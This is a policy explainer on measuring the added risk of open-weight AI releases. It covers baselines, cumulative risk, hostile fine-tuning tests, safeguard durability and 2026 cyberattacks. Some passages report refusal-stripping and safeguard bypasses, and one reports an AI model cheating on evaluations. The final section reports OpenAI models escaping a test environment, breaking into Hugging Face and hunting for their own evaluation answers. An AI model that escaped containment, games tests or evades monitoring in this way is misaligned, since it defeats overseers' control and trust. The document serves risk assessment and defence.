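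The main choice in measuring added risk is which baseline to use, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. Readers can learn very little from a claim that a model "adds no significant risk" unless they know the baseline.

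*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss did about as well as other leading open models on a test of practical biology, and that the best models came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. A release like that adds little to what other models offer, but it could add a lot to what a novice can do with a search engine. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI's comparison with existing models as "based on a moving target".

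### Harm brought forward

The invented figures are yearly rates, and how long they last depends on what other developers do. If nobody else ever published an equal model, the release would add $20 million every year, or $100 million over five years. If an equal open model is going to appear in six months anyway, the release adds

$20 million per year × 0.5 years = $10 million

Without the release, the same harm would have occurred six months later, so the release only brought it forward.

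This is a strong argument for publishing when the developer really knows what its rivals will do, which it seldom does. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of an equal model in six months and a 30 per cent chance of none for five years. The expected addition over those five years is then

0.7 × $10 million + 0.3 × $100 million = $37 million

That is nearly four times the confident estimate, and most of it comes from the less likely case. The lag that AISI measured between closed and open models is a reasonable starting point, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a particular rival will publish. The calculation also treats every month as equally harmful. If defenders would have used the six months to repair their software, the early months are the most harmful.

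A harder problem arises when two developers each use the other's expected release to justify their own. Suppose both have equal models ready and each is certain the other will publish. Each calculates a marginal risk of roughly zero, so both publish, and neither company's assessment includes the extra $20 million a year.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who got cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause it. The worker would still have fallen ill if any one of the mines had not employed them, but courts in some countries hold all five liable.

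A comment under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives an extreme example with invented numbers. Each of three developers has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has a 90 per cent chance of failing to make it safe. With one developer, the risk of disaster is 72 per cent. A second raises it to 86.4 per cent and a third to 89.28 per cent. The third can say that it adds less than three percentage points, but its contribution is small because the total risk is already so high.

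### When small additions pile up

The most serious objection to marginal risk is that every release can pass while the total keeps growing. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 per cent over the level it found, the result is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or an increase of about 63 per cent. Fifteen such releases would double the risk. A rule that allowed no more than 5 per cent at a time would stop a single model that raised the risk by 63 per cent, yet it would let the same increase through in ten instalments.

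As *marginal risk is bs* notes, developers can therefore pass by taking smaller steps, and each additional company makes the total risk grow faster. If ten companies each add 1 per cent a month, the total grows by about 10 per cent a month and would more than triple in a year. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their own previous one, because nobody can recall open weights.

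The arithmetic shows that a large rise could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that one has happened. Defences also improve. If each release raised the risk by 5 per cent and better security then cut it by 4 per cent, ten releases would raise it by about 8 per cent in total (1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008, and 1.008¹⁰ ≈ 1.08). Whether defenders keep up is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between hacking and biology.

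One remedy is a fixed baseline. Suppose a government measures every model against the technology of 2023 and allows a total increase in risk of 20 per cent. Three releases that each raise the risk by 5 per cent would pass, bringing the total increase to about 16 per cent, but a fourth would fail because it would bring the total to nearly 22. This stops the drift, but the fourth developer is refused partly because of the risk the earlier three added, and the refusal doesn't remove that risk. It also gets harder every year to estimate what criminals would be doing if AI had stopped advancing in 2023.

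Another remedy is to cap total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries do roughly this, deciding beforehand what level of risk is acceptable and testing each system against it. To do the same for AI, somebody would first have to estimate the total risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate added risk. The researchers break a scenario into steps and use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate each step as it would be without language models. They then estimate how the models change each step. This should work better for ordinary cybercrime, which has a long record, than for engineered pandemics, which have almost none.

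A cap also has to be divided among developers. If they may publish until the cap is reached, each has a reason to hurry. As an alternative, *marginal risk is bs* mentions a permitted rate of increase, though its author hasn't seen anyone propose one.

A regulator needs both measurements. The comparison with existing models shows how much blocking the next release would help, and the total shows whether the overall risk is acceptable. If the total is too high and the next release adds almost nothing, blocking it won't help much, but stronger defences or a rule that binds all developers might. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. With open weights, that reduction would have to come mostly from defences.

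### Clauses that let a developer follow its rivals

Some developers have written the comparison with rivals into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that 13 organisations had published safety policies by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to their models' risk relative to what competitors or others had already made available.

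Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy set more conditions for relaxing its safeguards after a rival's release. The company had to rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

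The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's policy counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If that test is read literally, two models that could each enable the same catastrophe would both fall outside the critical category, because the catastrophe could occur with either one.

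Companies revise these documents often, so it is worth checking the version in force before relying on one of these clauses. For example, Google DeepMind added a line in February 2025 that made its adoption of some protocols depend on what other organisations did, and removed it in September.

The clauses make some sense, because a safeguard costs money and protects nobody if every criminal can get the same help from another model. But Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse to stay at the same level: criminals must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

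The condition about switching probably doesn't hold for the largest open models. Someone who can't afford the hardware for Kimi K3, and doesn't want to leave traces with a hosting company, would benefit if a closed service relaxed its filters. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model, regardless of what rivals have released.

Other industries also make comparisons. European transport rules, for example, require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the baseline is the best available system. The AI clauses instead allow a developer to move towards the least protected one. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

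Because of these clauses, an open release may also add a risk that comparisons usually miss. Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, so a closed developer with an equally capable model can cite the release as a reason to relax its own safeguards. However, an open rival is easier to check than a closed one, because anyone with enough hardware can download and test it.

### Who has to prove what

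In 2023 President Biden ordered a report on whether the government should restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

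NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in wide circulation. The last comparison matters to people running models at home, because if thousands of people have a model, taking it from one lawful user barely changes the total risk. NTIA reasoned that a restriction works best on models that developers have not yet released widely.

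NTIA also warned against misusing the method to argue that distributing an unsafe system is wise because equally unsafe ones already exist.

The agency wanted the government to keep a list of specific risks, each with warning signs, thresholds and possible responses. Restrictions on access would come into consideration once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. An appendix illustrates this with a grid for weapons, which NTIA offers as an example of the process and not as a proposal. One side of the grid shows how much education a person would need to build the weapon with a model's help, and the other shows how hard the materials are to get:

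- If the model helps only people with doctorates, and the materials come from heavily regulated suppliers, the government does nothing.
- If it helps people with a master's degree, and specialist suppliers sell the materials without legal restrictions, the government considers restricting either the models or the materials.
- If it helps an average adult, and the materials are already under heavy regulation, the only response in the grid is to restrict the models.

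A limit on models is therefore one of several options in most cells of the grid. It is the only option when a model helps people with little training and the state has already tightened control of the materials.

For its report, NTIA followed the president's order and studied only models with at least 10 billion parameters. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a web version of part of the report, concedes that people use much smaller models to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. These are the harms for which Kapoor and colleagues found the best evidence, and they fell outside the report's definition.

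Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had argued for more caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open software had usually done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some models to become that capable soon, and argued that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially".

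Seger and colleagues say that open software tends to help defenders because many people can find and repair its flaws, but that highly capable models may help attackers more. Fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities as well as remove safeguards, and flaws in a model are hard to repair. Seger and colleagues suggest gradual release and controlled access for researchers and auditors, and they want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. A model could become safe to publish later, as society's defences improve.

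Their paper was among the seven that Kapoor and colleagues scored. Kapoor's group found that, on cyberattacks, it gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident and did not compare open models with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards users had defeated. This is fair criticism of the paper as a measurement of risk, but it matters less to the paper's warning about future models, which cannot yet have a record of incidents. NTIA faced the same problem and admitted that evidence for a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released.

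Seger and colleagues would open some models later, and NTIA would restrict some if the evidence changed, so they disagree about what to do in the meantime. A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. This favours Seger and colleagues where the possible harm is extreme. For lesser harms NTIA has the better case, because withholding models also does harm, including by preventing research that would show how dangerous they are.

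NTIA's finding of insufficient evidence is also a judgement about the models of mid-2024, so it cannot settle an argument about a model released in 2026. Özcan and colleagues note that President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025.

Much of NTIA's plan depends on what it calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. The government would watch the best closed models for early warning and act before the open ones caught up. If the runway is now the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, few legislatures could pass a law in that time. A government that wants to wait for evidence would have to agree on its thresholds and legal powers before the warning comes.

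## Testing what a model can do after others have altered it

Estimating the risk a release adds requires measuring what the new model can do, and developers usually measure the version they are about to publish. This makes sense for a closed model, because the developer decides which version customers get. But a developer who publishes weights is in effect releasing everything that others can make from them, so testing the published version covers only the starting point. In early September 2026, the download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 quantised and three fine-tuned versions.

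### Why refusal rates are weak evidence

Two kinds of alteration matter most for safety. First, people can train away a model's refusals, which is cheap and common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose in the thousands. Second, people can make a model better at a dangerous task by training it further in that field or connecting it to tools such as a web browser.

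A refusal rate measures how a model behaves only for users who leave it unaltered. Yet developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated misuse mainly by counting refusals, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can change with more training. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from the later stages of training. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai writes that this ability developed "faster than we expected". Nobody could have predicted the jump by testing GLM-5.2 only as shipped. However, Z.ai has far more skill and computing power than most people who would misuse a model, so its result is closer to an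 upper limit than to what an ordinary criminal could do.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that only well-resourced groups can fine-tune the largest models, but that one such group can pass its altered copy to many others. This is a good reason for testers to assume an attacker as capable as the strongest group likely to try altering the model, even if nearly all users have neither the money nor the wish to do so.

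### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what the model could do if others altered it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to alter the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion parameters. They left out the smaller version, which fits on a laptop, because it is less capable.

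A short round of additional training cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering its score on a general science test. The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They did not test AI self-improvement, a third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from being capable of it. They published only an outline of their methods and kept the altered weights private.

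For biology, they compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that didn't refuse requests. This version represented the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it past its refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

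| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
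| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Set by 12 biologists with doctorates | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | – | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

On the written answers, the version OpenAI released scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version scored higher than the experts. Testing only the released version would have shown no ability. The altered version still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

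Training for hacking achieved much less. The researchers used 264 puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately weak software to find a hidden piece of text. The model's improvement on professional-level puzzles held out of training was smaller than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. Every model scored 0 per cent in five simulated networks unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could retry that often unnoticed, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

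OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that the altered model was generally weaker than o3, which was itself below High, and that on most biology tests some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what the best models could do. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

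The researchers didn't alter the rival open models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they may have underestimated the absolute level of danger, because they had little training data, used simple tools and didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in building a weapon. OpenAI was also examining its own product, except in the part done by SecureBio.

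Neither half of the argument applies to a release today. The finding that training barely improved hacking now seems specific to the models of 2025. The altered gpt-oss failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and stopping too soon, and newer models are much better at long tasks. The comparison with existing open models is no longer reassuring, because those models are now so much stronger that a new one could add little to them and still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that a series of releases could reach High without any single large step, and that even small open models might get there if progress continued.

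### Tests of the open models of 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published tests of this kind before release. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 gives scores on 16 benchmarks, three of them about hacking, but none for a deliberately altered version. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. That is more care than many developers take, but such work mostly improves the model's refusals, which users can remove. Three months later, the framework that Z.ai co-wrote described worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open release.

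Government testers have filled part of the gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on rented servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It didn't need Z.ai's permission, which is an advantage of open weights.

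CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one score and compares it with the scores of earlier models. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored about the same overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and about the same in hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026. In April, CAISI (2026) estimated that another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier.

For its main capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to see what the models could do at their best, but it didn't test any model with its trained-in refusals removed. This probably made little difference for hacking, since GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten attack-building tasks in the safeguards test. It matters more in biology, where CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.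 The results show that GLM-5.2 answers such questions more readily than American models do, but not how much it could help somebody build a weapon.

CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only written prompts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with the same limit, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware can repeat the test.

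CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared after the weights were public, so it could warn defenders but not inform the decision to publish. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute were quicker with Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when Moonshot was already offering the model as a service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On the simulated company network where GLM-5.2 had stalled at around step 11 of 32, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

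This was an outside check before release, but it was narrow. It covered only hacking, Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes didn't report on an altered version. Four days also left little time to act on a bad result. Methods are still developing, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating how much AI helps people with a task.

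### Attempts to make safeguards last

Worst-case tests would be less alarming if developers could build safeguards that survived alteration. Most attempts add the protection near the end of training, and it seldom lasts. Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other people attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each one a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

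In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the data before training, so that the model never learned the material. The multi-stage filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

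Tenfold resistance may be less protection than it sounds. The filtered models withstood thousands of training steps, but Casper and colleagues note that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would still have to collect suitable training texts, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, so this caution comes partly from people who developed the method.

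Search is harder to guard against. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model that has never learned a subject may be worse at finding the right paper, as a layman is, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. A user running a model at home can connect it to the web, with no provider to block the search.

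The filter also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering appears to work for whole areas of science, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or for very narrow topics. OpenAI had tried a milder version with gpt-oss, roughly halving the text from several biology collections, and found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering helps against hacking.

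Filtering also produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants one version for the public and another for a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train twice, which Anthropic considers too expensive for frontier models. In 2026 researchers from Anthropic and AE Studio published GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), a method that aims to produce both versions from one training run. This is the modular research that Amodei mentioned in July.

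AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes how GRAM adds small groups of artificial neurons to every layer of the network and reserves each group, or module, for one sensitive field, such as virology. The virology module switches on and learns when the training text concerns virology. On general text, the core of the network learns, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the model works with any combination of modules. After training, the developer can delete a module, which should remove much of the model's knowledge of that field. A developer could then publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model only to vetted users on its own servers.

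The researchers tried four fields, which gives 16 combinations of modules switched on or off. They used a "compute ratio" to measure how much knowledge remained after a deletion. A ratio of 0.5 on virology text means the model predicts such text as well as an ordinary model halfway through its training. *Anthropic Develops GRAM* (2026) reports that deleting a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did and left general performance intact. AE Studio adds that the removal held up when attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. When the researchers had labels for only part of the sensitive text, as a real developer would, GRAM removed more than filtering did.

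The largest model tested with GRAM had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Size matters because the ratio is relative. Anthropic acknowledges that larger models remain better in absolute terms at the supposedly forgotten subjects, so a very large model could lose most of its knowledge of virology and still know more than a small one that had lost none. Predicting text about computer security is also very different from breaking into a network, and deleting a module might not stop a model from using a paper that someone gives it. GRAM is a promising way to publish less than the whole model, but it has not yet been shown to work at the sizes that worry governments.

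### Judging a pre-release report

For a model near the frontier, a report supports a decision to publish only if it contains the following:

1. Results for an altered version. The testers should have removed the refusals, trained the model further in each field of concern and given it tools, and they should state how much skill, money and data they used. A low score means little if nobody tried hard to raise it.

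2. A limit chosen before the tests, above which the developer would not publish. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai wants stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, since no outer filter will catch what the refusals miss.

3. A comparison with the best open models available that week, altered in the same way if the developer can afford it, and with human experts.

4. A check by outsiders who have no stake in the release, early enough to change the decision. They need enough access to alter the model themselves.

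5. For any claim that a safeguard will last, an attack by people who didn't build it.

6. A list of the dangers nobody tested and the reasons.

The easiest fault to spot is a failure to test an altered version of the model, since reports with this fault usually give refusal rates instead. Weak comparisons are easier to overlook. The assessment of Kimi K3 placed it well below the best closed models, but attackers can't download those models. K3 also beat GLM-5.2, the best open model before it, on the same tests. That comparison is the better guide to what publishing K3 added.

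Standard forms could help expose omissions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card with checkboxes for whether the publisher repeated its safety tests after further training, compared the results with the base model's, and confirmed by testing that users can bypass the safeguards. A ticked box doesn't show how hard the testers tried, so the card would still need details of the tests.

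A report that fails on these points leaves open whether the model is dangerous. Not every release needs such a report. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a larger budget than most university groups could afford, and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models. A much cheaper check should be enough for a small model that trails existing open ones on ordinary tests, because an attacker would gain more by altering one of the stronger models already available.

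## Checking the record: attacks, defence and ordinary use

Tests before release can only predict how people will use a model. By the end of 2026, there was also some evidence of actual use, including a wave of break-ins at South Korean banks and an investigation in which an open model helped the victim. How much an attacker gains from an open model depends first on how far it lags behind closed models.

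### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model whose score an open model matches and counting the months between their release dates. For its July 2026 estimate, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require ten years of experience in the field. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, ten times each on the main one.

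| Test | Open model | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (it fell below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The headline figure of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may be bad at carrying out a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't tune its setup to get their best performance.

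The same lag in months can mean a small or large difference in ability. If closed models have barely improved in half a year, an open model six months behind is nearly as good. But in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat them.

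Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, through practice in controlled environments. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects. The company rated 1,097 of them medium severity or higher, and some were about 40 years old.

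On 29 September Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits as well as find flaws, meaning it can turn a flaw into a working attack without human help. They put it in the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers' results are consistent with its report. On 17 September CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

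A measurement by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is harder to reconcile with this. It uses the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right if the model is better at some tasks than others, and SC Media notes that it did less well than Western models on other security and programming tests. Cheating may also make the scores less reliable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, but that in separate evaluations the model broke its instructions to reach correct answers.

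A regulator who plans around an average lag could therefore overestimate the lag for the skill that matters. For building exploits, it was under five months, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

These abilities also have to be compared with what people could already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos. That point is about skilled researchers, though, and the autumn attacks raised the question of what less skilled people can now do.

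### The attacks of autumn 2026

News of break-ins at South Korean financial companies emerged on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By mid-October the attacks had affected 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

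The American security company CrowdStrike traced some of the attacker's infrastructure and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Lee (2026) summarises the findings in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool for automated penetration testing, which companies normally use to look for weaknesses in their own systems. ARTEX can scan for flaws and plan a route through a network, but it needs a language model for the reasoning. The attacker mostly ran it with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from a developer of open-weight models. In separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the closed Grok 4.6.

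It's unclear what open weights contributed, because Lee doesn't say whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model on a private machine or paid for it as an online service. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, publishing the weights contributed nothing directly, and the company could have monitored the requests and closed the account, as with any customer. The use of Grok doesn't prove that a closed model would have done just as well, because at least one of the Claude Code sessions was about drafting a résumé.

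The banks' own weaknesses also contributed. Park reports that regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October. The head of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". A patient hacker with older tools might have breached some of these firms.

President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. This case is poor evidence for that, because nobody knows how skilled the attacker was. Press reports such as Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) described a 26-year-old in China. That age comes from a security researcher's résumé that may be fictitious. The attacker had first typed in a birth date that would make them 19. Police were also considering whether an organised group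 was responsible. To isolate the model's contribution, somebody would have to run ARTEX with several open and closed models against copies of the same networks.

A second campaign with ARTEX gives a better idea of what cheap models add. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a spying group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) reports that the group has links to China and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, with a human operator directing many agents at once. The group has been active since 2021, so it could plainly hack before it had these tools. They let it work faster and attack many targets in parallel.

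In one of these intrusions the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone. At the advertised prices AISI used, a test run of 100 million tokens costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a rough estimate is

14 × $1.19 ≈ $17, against 14 × $85 = $1,190

The group may have used a different DeepSeek model, and planning may involve a different mix of reading and writing, so only the ratio between the two costs is useful. A spy agency could afford either. A criminal who spent as much on each of 200 targets would pay a total of about $3,300 or $238,000. These prices are for hosted services, so they can't be used to draw conclusions about people who run models at home.

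Ordinary defences still made a difference. Trent reports that the agents deliberately avoided machines with modern protective software. AISI notes that by July the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences. An attacker who lost access to cheap open models might switch to a stolen account with a closed provider, in which case a limit on open models would move some attacks to closed models without preventing them.

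### What running a model locally hides

Local inference does give attackers one advantage over a cheap service or a stolen account, because no company keeps a record of what they ask. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this privacy could change the criminal economy more than any single new skill, because it lets gangs use AI agents at every stage of an attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, which is evidence of interest but not of successful attacks.

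The clearest example is Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. *THE OFFLINE TURN*, a post by cyberwarrior76, describes how the group moved its AI work offline, where account bans, usage logs and filters don't apply. The post calls this an adaptation rather than a breakthrough. Across the major published investigations, AI has made North Korean operations faster, more numerous and more polished.

Kimsuky's move also makes the statistics less reliable. Much of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from the logs of companies that sell access to closed models. When an attacker switches to a local model, those companies can no longer log its activity, and investigators have to find the attacker's servers or wait for it to make a mistake. Comparing the number of known attacks that used closed and open models would therefore make local models look safer than they are, but it would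 be just as wrong to assume that every unexplained attack used a local model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented use of an open model for defence took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which distributes such models and so has an interest in the story. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder was an automated agent, but Hugging Face didn't yet know whose.

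It turned out to be OpenAI's. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that two of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and searched for the answers to their own evaluation. OpenAI (2026) has since asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

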